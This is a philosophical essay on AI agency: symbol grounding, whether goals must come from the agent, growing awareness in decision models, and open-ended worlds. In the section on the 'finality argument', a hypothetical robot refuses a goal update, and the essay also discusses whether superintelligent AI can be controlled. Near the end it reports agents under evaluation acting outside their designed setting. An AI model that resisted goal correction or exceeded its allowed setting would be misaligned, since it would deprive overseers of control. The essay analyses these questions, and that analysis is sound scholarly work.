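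An experimenter could test how much the model relied on this connection by secretly swapping "blocked" and "clear" in the camera's messages. A model that followed only the words' usual meanings would keep choosing the wrong corridor. One that also used the results of its trips could notice that "clear" now preceded long delays and reinterpret the word. That change would be evidence that its use of the words depended on the corridors themselves, though Harnad would still want a much wider range of abilities.

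However, performance can be a misleading sign of whether a system's symbols have meaning. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) argues that a system can give coherent explanations without tracking what they describe, and can track causes correctly yet fail to act effectively. For example, a language model might explain fluently why corridors get blocked without using the camera feed. Another might represent every blockage correctly but plan so slowly that the crate arrives late. The paper examines two domains, which it treats as enough to show that such gaps can occur, but not how often.

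## Whether an agent's goals must come from the agent itself

Even if the corridor robot's word "blocked" refers to real blockages, the robot may be avoiding them only because its engineers wanted fast deliveries. Some critics conclude that it is not a real agent. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A real agent is the source of its own goals.
2. An AI system's goals come from its designers, its training or its prompts.
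3. So an AI system is not a real agent, and a decision model of it describes other people's purposes.

The second premise is part of Rehak's case against AI agency, and it doesn't depend on determinism. He adds that manufacturers and operators modify a system that fails to serve its purpose, which he takes as a further sign that it is a tool. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, accept that humans mostly specify the goals of today's AI agents, as when a passenger gives a driverless car a destination. But they deny that agency in general works this way, since humans and other natural agents form and modify their own end goals.

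A decision model cannot settle whether an agent's goals must come from the agent itself, because it takes utilities as given, whether engineers typed them in or training produced them. An analyst could add an earlier decision in which the robot chooses whether its utilities count minutes or battery charge. But that decision would need its own utilities, and the same question would arise about them.

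### Goals that come from self-production

Jaeger (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that only living things set their own goals, because only they produce themselves. A cell's metabolism makes proteins and lipids, but these fold and assemble correctly only under the right internal conditions. The cell's membrane and transport proteins maintain those conditions, and they are themselves products of the metabolism. Biologists call this self-production autopoiesis. For Jaeger, continuing to produce itself is an organism's primary goal, and nobody gave it that goal. A bacterium that swims towards food is pursuing this goal, and it needs no thoughts or intentions to do so.

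He argues that a program always works towards something that a programmer, designer or data scientist wanted. This is true even of a language model, whose task may be as general as completing phrases.

Jaeger accepts that computers can simulate self-production, and notes that some programs can rewrite their own rules. He thinks a simulation would still not be alive, partly because computers keep software separate from hardware. In a cell, the molecules that read the genetic code are products of that code. A simulated cell would make simulated proteins, but not the hardware that runs the simulation.

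The argument depends most on the premise that a goal belongs to a system only if it arises from the system's self-production. Jaeger could be right about cells even if this premise is false. Many human goals, such as finishing a PhD, have little to do with staying alive, and some work against it. He explains most cases of self-sacrifice by the benefit to offspring, relatives or other members of the species. But a person who risks their life to save a stranger's dog is still pursuing their own goal. Self-production might be necessary for having any goals at all, but that would need a separate argument.

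Jaeger's conclusion about machines also relies partly on a definition. He defines a machine as a mechanism whose purpose was imposed by an external agent. No machine could then be the source of its own purpose, but whether every AI system fits this definition is an open question.

### Intentions and the first person

The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker argued in 1981 that computers cannot act. Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, sets out her argument in detail. In short, it runs:

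1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. Forming an intention means thinking "I shall do A" and endorsing the thought, which requires a first-person perspective.
3. Machines only transform inputs according to rules, and no amount of third-person information produces a first-person perspective.
4. So machines cannot be agents.

The story of Oedipus shows what a first-person perspective adds. Oedipus could demand a search for the killer of Laius without knowing that he was the killer. Similarly, robot 7 could store the sentence "robot 7 has a low battery" and not go to the charger, because nothing connected the name "robot 7" with its own controls. An engineer could easily add that connection, but Baker also requires an agent to be conscious that its thoughts are its own.

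The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Berkich rejects it in favour of Davidson's version of the causal theory of action, which contains no reference to a first-person perspective.

Davidson's account requires an agent to have a belief about what it is doing, but Berkich argues that this belief doesn't have to involve self-consciousness. The agent only needs to represent itself in some way. A caveman escaping from a sabre-toothed tiger would lose valuable seconds if he first had to think "I shall climb this tree".

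Berkich also thinks the third premise relies on too narrow an idea of programming. He compares this kind of programming to a toy car that follows the route its owner has cut into a plastic disk. Robots that sense and learn can use information their programmers never had. The Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, for example, got their destinations from mission control but mapped the terrain and chose their own routes. Berkich considers this to be intention-formation "of the crudest sort".

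The rovers are good evidence that machines can form intentions, at least on Davidson's account. They are much weaker evidence that machines can originate goals, because the rovers chose only the means.

Baker later distinguished a robust first-person perspective, which only persons have, from a rudimentary one that infants and many animals also have. A dog, for example, can dig up a bone it buried without a concept of itself. Berkich suggests that extending this distinction to machines might allow for minimal machine agents. He notes that Baker did not explain how children develop the robust perspective from the rudimentary one.

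### A higher level with its own laws

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, try to describe a physical system that determines its own actions. They distinguish four levels of agency:

1. **Goal-directedness:** the system pursues a goal.
2. **Goal-switching:** it changes from one goal to another.
3. **Goal-generating:** it produces new goals.
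4. **Agent determinism:** the agent itself determines what it does, through laws that apply at its own level.

The corridor robot reaches the first level, and a robot that alternates between delivering and recharging might reach the second. For the fourth, Ohmura and colleagues propose a system with two laws. Leaving out some variables, these are

x_next = p(x, error(c, x))
c_next = P(c).

Here *x* stands for physical quantities, such as the strengths of connections in a neural network, that determine which functions the network computes. The symbols *c* specify an equation that the functions should satisfy, and the error is the difference between its two sides. The lower-level law *p* adjusts the quantities to reduce the error, while the higher-level law *P* changes the equation.

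Suppose function X multiplies a number by 3 and function Y adds 2. The equation requires both orders to give the same result. Starting from 5, adding first gives (5 + 2) × 3 = 21, while multiplying first gives 5 × 3 + 2 = 17, so the error is 4. The lower level can remove the error by reducing the multiplier to 1, after which both orders give 7.

The system then stays unchanged until the higher level changes the equation. Suppose the new equation requires X and Y to give the same result. X currently gives 5 and Y gives 7, so the system starts adjusting again. According to Ohmura and colleagues, this change of equation starts an action, and the higher-level law plays the role of "I".

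A computer could run this example with a short program that stores two numbers and an equation, and Ohmura and colleagues also say their model can be physically implemented. But they claim that the higher level is independent of the lower one. In a computer, the higher level would be independent of the numbers but not of the machine's complete physical state, because the equation would be in the same memory as the numbers and a single rule could describe how the whole memory changes.

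The formula also places few limits on the higher-level law. A robot could satisfy the formula by moving to the next equation on a list every hour. If an engineer wrote the list and the timing rule, a critic could still say the goals came from the engineer. Ohmura and colleagues acknowledge that it is "not yet fully clear" how a system would determine meaningful goals internally.

### Strawson's regress

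To satisfy the critic, the robot would have to choose the rule that selects its goals, but it would need another rule to make that choice. Galen Strawson uses a regress of this kind to argue that nobody can be ultimately morally responsible for what they do. The version in Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, can be adapted to goals:

1. To be the ultimate source of a goal, an agent must choose it for reasons.
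2. Choosing for reasons requires preferences or values that the agent already has.
3. The agent must also be the source of those preferences, or the goal ultimately comes from elsewhere.
4. It must therefore have chosen them on the basis of still earlier preferences, and so on without end.

People start with a character that comes from heredity and early experience. They can change it later, but how they try and how well they succeed depend on the character they already have. The requirement that agents originate their own goals therefore excludes people as well as robots.

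Chance does not stop the regress, because if a random number generator picked the robot's goal, the robot would be no more the source of that goal than before. Strawson also considers a self that stands apart from a person's character and decides which desires to follow. He argues that this self would decide as it does because of how it is, so the same question arises about the self.

Strawson's conclusion is about a kind of responsibility so strong that it would at least make sense to suppose eternal heaven or hell could be just. He does not deny that people have goals. Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, rejects even this conclusion, and argues that common sense partly supports and partly contradicts the idea that people must create themselves to be responsible. If Hartman is right that responsibility doesn't require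 self-creation, it is hard to see why having a goal would.

Jaeger's argument avoids the regress because a bacterium doesn't choose to stay alive. But if an organism can have a goal it never chose, the critic needs a reason other than lack of choice to exclude goals that come from training. Natural selection shaped the bacterium's responses, much as training shapes those of a neural network.

Engineers, unlike natural selection, have purposes, so it makes sense to say that they use the robot. That doesn't show that the robot has no goals. Parents may raise a child to become a doctor because they want the prestige, but if the child grows up wanting to heal people, he or she has that goal whatever the parents wanted.

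### Standards that do not require self-creation

Many theories of autonomy consider how people relate to their goals rather than whether they created them. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) discusses several. On Harry Frankfurt's theory, an autonomous person acts on desires that they want to have. A smoker who wishes they didn't want a cigarette would fail this test. Gary Watson's work concerns whether people endorse their values on reflection. Neither standard leads to Strawson's regress if people need not have chosen the outlook from which they endorse a goal.

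Endorsement is a weak test on its own, because a designer could install it along with the goal. Similarly, growing up under oppression can teach people to approve of the values it gave them. Some theories therefore also require that a person's values not result from oppression or manipulation.

Formosa and colleagues think current AI systems resemble people with such an upbringing, because training imposes values that the systems can't critically revise. But the comparison gives the objection little support, because people whom oppression has made less autonomous still have goals and act on them. Formosa and colleagues deny that current systems have even basic agency for a different reason, which is that the systems don't adapt to their surroundings as flexibly as a bacterium does.

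A second standard is responsiveness to reasons. A goal meets this standard if the agent would change or abandon the goal on discovering a strong enough reason against it. If a warehouse robot learned that its speed was frightening the staff and then gave less weight to speed, this would be some evidence of responsiveness. But if its engineers had included the comfort of staff in its utilities from the start, the robot would only have learned a new fact about how to achieve its existing goals.

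The ability to revise goals is more demanding, because the agent must be able to change what it ultimately pursues. It also comes in degrees. People can give up a career or a political cause, but few could decide to stop disliking pain.

### Representing a change of goals

A standard decision model can represent some apparent changes of goal as learning. Suppose a robot's fixed goal is to do what the packing staff want, and it thinks there is a 60% chance that they want speed and a 40% chance that they want undamaged crates.

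| | Staff want speed (60%) | Staff want undamaged crates (40%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the short corridor | −14 | −20 | −16.4 |
| Take the long corridor | −15 | −15 | −15 |

The robot takes the long corridor. If the staff then tell it that they want speed, its beliefs change and it switches to the short one. Its goal stays the same, although an observer might think it had changed.

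A model by Franz Dietrich and Christian List goes further and represents changes in preferences that don't come from new information. In their model, an agent's preferences depend on which properties of the options motivate it at the time. Let M be the set of motivating properties. The agent likes option *x* at least as much as option *y* if

(properties of *x* in M) ≥ (properties of *y* in M),

where ≥ is a fixed ranking of sets of properties. Suppose the short corridor is fast and crowded, and the long one is neither. If only speed motivates the robot, it compares "fast" with no motivating properties and prefers the short corridor. If crowding starts to motivate it too, it compares "fast and crowded" with none, and may prefer the long corridor. The robot knew about the crowding all along.

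This is a real change in what the agent cares about. The model can represent it without explaining why crowding began to matter, but still takes the ranking of sets as given. As Strawson's regress would suggest, explaining one preference relies on others that the agent did not choose.

### Whether a rational agent would keep its final goal

An agent that can change its final goal may have a reason not to. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, describes a "finality argument" that he attributes to Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Steve Omohundro, among others. The argument is that a rational agent judges every action by its current final goal, so it will never adopt a different one, because doing so would make the current goal harder to achieve.

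Suppose engineers offer the robot an update that would make it minimise wear on the floor instead of travel time. With the update, it would always take the long corridor. The robot judges both futures by travel time, so over 100 trips it expects to score −1,400 if it keeps its goal and −1,500 if it accepts the update. It therefore refuses the update.

But "never" is too strong. The robot would accept the update if doing so also gave it access to a smooth new corridor that took 12 minutes, and the updated robot would use that corridor. The score would then be −1,200. The argument also applies only to an agent that considers how its goal might change. A robot that planned as if its goal were permanent would have no reason to resist an update.

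Totschnig has two further objections. The first is that an agent's understanding of its goal depends on its understanding of the world. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligent AI with the goal of producing paper clips turns the whole universe into them. Totschnig takes up Steve Petersen's question of whether an object would still be a paper clip if there were no paper left and nobody to use it. If the AI decided that it would not be, it would stop long before using up the universe. Technical definitions don't remove the problem, because they rely on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. A goal that mentioned phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed in, would be hard to interpret today.

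This makes it hard to predict what an AI would do with a goal, but the AI might still be pursuing the same goal, as it understands it. Totschnig acknowledges that his opponents could say this. A decision model can represent such a reinterpretation the same way it represents the robot's uncertainty about the packing staff, if someone has listed the possible interpretations in advance.

His second objection is that an AI with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are. It would know that a goal needs support from some value or principle, and it would adopt only goals it considered valid. He thinks people sometimes change the direction of their lives because they judge their goals in this way, and not just because their motives are confused, as defenders of the finality argument suggest.

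Totschnig calls this argument "incontrovertible", but it assumes that an agent's judgements about validity would control what it pursues. An AI could understand that people expect goals to have a justification, and even conclude that its own goal had none, without changing its behaviour. People can likewise understand the rules of a religion without feeling bound by them. Totschnig expects an AI to change its goal whichever of the main theories of where values come from is true, including the subjectivist theory that they come from the agent's own will. But if an AI's will consisted only of wanting more paper clips, that theory would give it no reason to want anything else.

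He concludes that people need not fear a paper-clip AI and cannot hope to control a superintelligent one. The first claim does not follow, because an AI that abandoned paper clips could adopt another goal just as harmful. Its choice would depend on which considerations it responded to, and its designers or its training would have shaped those responses too.

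## What a fixed list of options and states leaves out

In a closed model, someone has to fix the options, states and vocabulary, as well as the possible interpretations of a goal, before the agent starts to reason. New information can change the probabilities, and so the choice, but it can't add an option or a state. Bayes' rule only moves probability between states already on the list.

*The use of knowledge in open-ended systems* (2024) defines the opposite case. If Pₜ is the set of possibilities that an observer considers at time *t*, the sequence of these sets is open-ended when

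Pₜ₊₁ \ Pₜ ≠ ∅,

which means that the later set contains at least one possibility missing from the earlier one.

Savage restricted his theory to closed models he called "small worlds", simplified situations in which a person treats a few coarse states as if they were complete. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he wrote that people who took the proverb "look before you leap" to its extreme would have to choose a single policy for their whole lives, allowing for every possible state of the world. He thought this was ridiculous and that nobody could plan even a picnic that way. He admitted that he had no workable test for whether a small world was accurate enough.

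The corridor table is a small world. Its state "clear" covers mornings and evenings, wet and dry floors, and days with and without staff in the building.

### An option missing from the table

Suppose the robot finds that it can ask a person to carry the parcel. The person uses a staircase that the robot can't climb and reaches the packing station in 8 minutes. Staff agree to help 60% of the time. If they refuse, the robot loses 2 minutes and takes the short corridor.

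The new row needs new columns as well, because the old states don't specify whether the person would agree. If the person's answer is independent of blockages, the table becomes:

| | Clear, would agree (0.48) | Clear, would refuse (0.32) | Blocked, would agree (0.12) | Blocked, would refuse (0.08) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the short corridor | −10 | −10 | −30 | −30 | −14 |
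| Take the long corridor | −15 | −15 | −15 | −15 | −15 |
| Ask a person | −8 | −12 | −8 | −32 | −11.2 |

Asking is better than taking either corridor. The original table would still rank the short corridor first on every trip, and no change to its probabilities could make it rank asking first. An observer who used that table to predict the robot's behavior would also be wrong from the day the robot made its discovery.

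### How probabilities change when awareness grows

Decision theorists call such discoveries "growing awareness". The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for them in 2013. In their model, a state specifies the outcome of every option. A new option therefore splits the old states, as in the table above, while a new kind of outcome adds states. In both cases, the old possibilities keep their relative probabilities:

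P_new(s) / P_new(t) = P_old(s) / P_old(t).

Here *s* and *t* are any two old possibilities with probabilities above zero. In the larger table, "clear" still has a total probability of 0.8 and "blocked" 0.2, so the ratio is still 4 to 1.

Now suppose the robot, still choosing between the corridors, discovers that the short one has a fire door that someone may have locked. It gives this new state a probability of 10%. The rule divides the remaining 90% in the old ratio, so "clear" gets 72% and "blocked" gets 18%. If a locked door means a 40-minute trip, the short corridor scores

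0.72 × (−10) + 0.18 × (−30) + 0.10 × (−40) = −16.6,

and the robot switches to the long one. If it later learns that nobody ever locks the door, Bayes' rule restores the original 80% and 20%. Karni and Vierø call their approach "reverse Bayesianism" because it runs this kind of update backwards. The rule does not determine the 10% itself, which has to come from somewhere else.

The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argued in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021) that rationality does not always require the old ratios to stay the same, because a new idea can be evidence about old ones. For example, once the robot thinks of staff as possible helpers, it may realise that they also clear away fallen boxes. If it knows that staff are on shift, it might lower its probability of a blockage from 20% to 5%, which changes the ratio from 4:1 to 19:1.

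A defender of the rule could say that the robot first becomes aware of the staff, keeping the old ratio, and then takes account of what they do. But these may never have been separate steps, since the robot may have thought of staff from the start as people who move boxes. Steele and Stefánsson argue more generally that growing awareness blurs the boundary between an agent's old commitments and its new ones.

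Another approach is to include a catch-all state that means "something I have not thought of". A robot could start with 72% for "clear", 18% for "blocked" and 10% for the catch-all. If it then discovered the fire door, it could move 6 percentage points from the catch-all to "locked" and leave the other probabilities unchanged.

The catch-all also needs a utility for each corridor. With the starting probabilities, the short corridor is the better choice unless the unforeseen event would make it more than 9 minutes worse than the long one. The robot has no basis for estimating that difference, because it doesn't know what the event is.

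A catch-all is even less useful as an option, since the robot can't carry out "something I have not thought of". But it can decide to look for other options. If a minute's search has a 30% chance of finding a route that saves 5 minutes, searching saves half a minute on average, after subtracting the minute spent. A decision model can represent the choice to search, but it doesn't describe how the search finds new options.

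### Kauffman, Roli and Jaeger on open worlds

The biologist Stuart Kauffman, the computer scientist Andrea Roli and Jaeger argue that no program can, in general, find new options. They rely on the psychologist James Gibson's idea of an affordance, something an object or place offers an agent. A step, for example, affords climbing.

Kauffman and Roli (2021) argue in *The World Is Not a Theorem* that the number of uses of a screwdriver is "indefinite". People can use one to drive screws, open a can of paint, or wedge a door. They can also tie it to a stick to spear fish, or rent out the spear for 5% of the catch. Nobody in 1265 could have used a screwdriver to short an electrical connection, and nobody now knows what people will do with one in a thousand years. Kauffman and Roli add that the uses have no natural order and that nobody can deduce one from another. For example, the fact that an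 engine block makes a good paperweight doesn't imply that its corners can crack coconuts.

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, apply this to AI. They compare a program's possibilities to the huge number of ways LEGO bricks are designed to fit together. With sticky tape and a cutter, a person can also reshape the bricks and join them in other ways, so nobody can list the possibilities in advance. They think organisms deal with the world in this second way, whereas programs only recombine categories they already have. They conclude that "Algorithms cannot jury-rig" and that some behaviour of organisms is not computable.

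This combines three claims that need separate support:

| Claim | Main argument for it |
|---|---|
| No finite list of options and states is enough | New uses appear as goals and surroundings change |
| No deduction from fixed axioms is enough | One use of an object does not imply another |
| No algorithm is enough | An agent must decide what is relevant before it can apply an algorithm |

### Whether a list could be long enough

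The screwdriver example is good evidence that no useful list of options will be complete. But a complete list can exist at a lower level of description. If the robot can send any of 16 signals to its motors and speaker ten times a second, there are about 10^722 sequences it could send in a minute. In some of them, the robot asks a person for help. This list is finite and includes everything the robot can do in that minute, but nobody could work out a utility for each entry.

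*Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013) argues that no algorithm can list all the uses of a screwdriver or search for a new one, because the uses are indefinite and have no natural order. This does not follow, because a program can produce every string of letters, ordered by length and then alphabetically. Its output will eventually include every English description of a use, even though the uses themselves have no order. The program would still have to pick out the descriptions that work, but a robot can test some of them by trying them.

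Kauffman and Roli also claim that set theory cannot apply to new affordances. One of its axioms is that two sets are identical if they have the same members, and nobody can prove whether a screwdriver and an engine block have the same uses. But the axiom doesn't require anyone to know the members. The people who will be born in 2100 form a set, although nobody can list them today.

*Towards a logic of affordances* (Gruszczyński, Menchón and colleagues, 2025) builds a formal theory of affordances as relations between an actor, an object and an environment. Kauffman and Roli could accept this, since they allow that mathematics can describe organisms at a given moment and explain an affordance once it has appeared. They deny that it can predict new ones.

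### Whether a program can find a new use

Roli and colleagues accept that a program could deduce that an engine block will crack coconuts if it had the right premises: that the block has hard, sharp corners, that hitting breakable things against such corners breaks them, and that coconuts are breakable. They object that a use someone has programmed in this way is not a discovery.

However, a robot can also get premises from its sensors. Roli and colleagues say that all algorithms operate deductively, which is true in the sense that a program and its inputs together, but not the program alone, determine its output. If the robot sees a person carry a crate upstairs and then starts asking for help, its behaviour follows from its program and what it saw, even though the engineers who wrote the program may never have considered the staircase.

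To show that sensors are not enough, Roli and colleagues imagine a robot that has to open a coconut and has only an engine block. By moving at random, it might bump into the block and detect that it is hard and sharp. But it wouldn't know that these properties mattered while "move to the left" did not. If the solution took several steps, the robot would have no way to measure its progress, so finding the solution would be "blind luck".

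If the robot could succeed by luck, though, an algorithm could find the use. The objection is then about how long the search would take, and earlier experience could shorten it. For example, a robot that had cracked nuts on stones would have a reason to try hard edges first. Roli and colleagues cite crows and chimpanzees as animals that improvise, and these animals also start with inherited tendencies and past experience.

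*Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) draws the same distinction in reply to a related argument by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith. Rapaport objects that they show only that artificial general intelligence is impossible in practice with current mathematics, not that it is logically impossible.

*CreativityBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can find unusual uses for tools. Its prompt for generating uses requires six for each part of an object, one normal and five for increasingly serious emergencies, along with the conditions in which each would fail. An agent could do well on uses that its own designers never considered. But because the test starts from listed uses, it is less suited to measuring whether an agent can find one that nobody has thought of.

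### Deciding what is relevant

A more direct argument against algorithms concerns relevance. Jaeger says that algorithms exist in what Savage called a "small world", where every problem has a defined start, a target and a set of possible solutions to search. Organisms live in a "large world", where information is scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading. They must turn a vague situation into a definite problem before they can solve it.

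In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue that no algorithm can completely determine which possibilities are relevant. To search for a solution, an algorithm needs a limited set of possibilities. Choosing that set is another problem, which needs its own set of possibilities, and so on without end.

A starting point that the agent did not have to choose would stop this regress. Bacteria have one, because they evolved mechanisms that distinguish nutrients from toxins. A program can also start with a rough filter from its design or training, and revise the filter when it leads to poor results. Jaeger and colleagues would reply that a bacterium's filter serves its own goal of staying alive, but this reply relies on Jaeger's separate claim that only living things have goals of their own.

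Jaeger and colleagues describe their argument as one about incompleteness and accept that programs can partly mimic the process. They compare it with Gödel's theorem, but that theorem concerns what a formal system can prove, and an agent can decide what is relevant without proving anything. Kauffman and Roli (2023), in *A third transition in science?*, call their case a "conceptual demonstration" rather than a mathematical proof, and doubt that a formal proof is possible. The claim that no algorithm is enough therefore has much weaker support than the claim about lists. Jaeger still treats judging which problems are relevant as a basic difference between organisms and AI, according to the notes to the podcast episode *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (Brain Inspired, 2026).

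### Undecidability as a mark of agency

Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, tries to prove a formal connection between autonomy and the limits of computation. The paper defines an autonomous agent as one that has internal states not fully determined by its current input, chooses actions partly based on those states, and can both read and change its environment.

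Azadi argues that such an agent, if it can achieve arbitrary goals, can carry out any computation a computer can. The agent's internal states act as the program, and the environment acts as the memory. An observer who could always predict whether the agent would reach a certain state could also predict whether any given program would stop. Turing proved that no algorithm can predict this for every program, so no algorithm can answer every such question about the agent.

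Azadi's proof depends mainly on the assumption about arbitrary goals, because it reaches universal computation by making the result of an arbitrary computation one of the agent's goals. No warehouse robot has to achieve goals like that. A robot that stores which corridor it took last and always takes the other one next meets all three conditions, since it has a memory, acts on it, and both senses and moves crates. Yet anyone can predict its route on every future trip.

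The result also rules out only a single algorithm that gives the right answer for every possible starting state. For any particular starting state, some program does give the right answer, because it only has to print "yes" or "no". The theorem therefore doesn't prevent an engineer from predicting what a particular robot will do on a given day.

Something can be unpredictable in Azadi's sense without being an agent, even if every autonomous agent is unpredictable in that sense. One of Azadi's examples is Rule 110, a row of zeros and ones in which a fixed rule updates each cell from its own value and those of its two neighbours. Researchers have proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation, so some questions about its long-term behaviour are undecidable. But it isn't trying to reach any pattern. The results of an agent that pursues a goal well are often easier to predict than the behaviour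 of Rule 110. If a competent robot is delivering a crate to the packing station, an observer who knows this can expect the crate to arrive, whichever route the robot takes.

Azadi also denies that AI systems can have genuine agency, citing Jaeger. The theorem does not support this, because a computer program can meet the three conditions and produce undecidable questions of the same kind. Azadi needs Jaeger's biological arguments to rule out agency in AI, and those don't depend on undecidability.

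Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, treats similar mathematics as a limit on agents rather than a source of agency. In a chaotic system, small measurement errors grow exponentially. If they double at every step, measuring a thousand times more accurately allows only about ten more steps of reliable prediction. Ganguly argues, with a proof sketch, that an agent cannot in general calculate how far ahead its predictions will remain accurate. On this view, undecidability gives an agent a reason to keep checking its surroundings, but not a goal to pursue.

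### Fixed programs in an open world

A program that never changes can still add to its own vocabulary and options if it keeps receiving new input. The robot that groups camera images adds to its vocabulary each time it gives a new group a symbol. It could add to its options by storing any sequence of signals that has a useful result. Suppose it plays a recorded request near a member of staff, and the crate reaches the packing station in 8 minutes. It could save the sequence under a new label, estimate how often it works, and add it to the table as a third row. Each table would stay closed while the robot used it, until the program replaced it with a new one.

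Roli and colleagues reply that designers still choose what a learning system measures and what counts as an improvement. This is true of the corridor robot, which keeps the new option because it saves time. But their objection is about where the robot's goal came from, and it doesn't show that the robot had the option all along.

They also say that an AI system's inputs entirely determine its outputs, and that none of its actions come from the history of its internal organisation. A commenter in *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, an online discussion, answers that a language model's trained weights and the text it has already processed form that kind of history. Two copies of a program that have learned from different experiences can respond differently to the same input.

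Artificial-life simulations give Roli and colleagues some evidence for their view. In Avida, digital organisms can evolve to exploit new sources of food, but only sources that the programmers made edible when they set up the simulation. Such simulations also tend to stop producing more complex organisms after a while. However, Avida has a closed world as well as a fixed program, while a warehouse robot with a fixed program still has staircases, people and fire doors around it, whether or not anyone has described them to it.

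An AI system can also take actions its designers did not plan for. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation acted outside the setting designed for them, so the designers' list of actions did not include everything the agents could do.

In theory, a learner can avoid relying on a short list of states by considering every computable environment from the start, as AIXI does. Its hypotheses include warehouses where people carry crates, even if it has no word for "person", so it would only need to give that possibility more weight as evidence arrived. But its set of hypotheses is still fixed, and no real computer can work through all of them. A robot with limited computing power has to leave most of them out, perhaps including those where it can ask for help.
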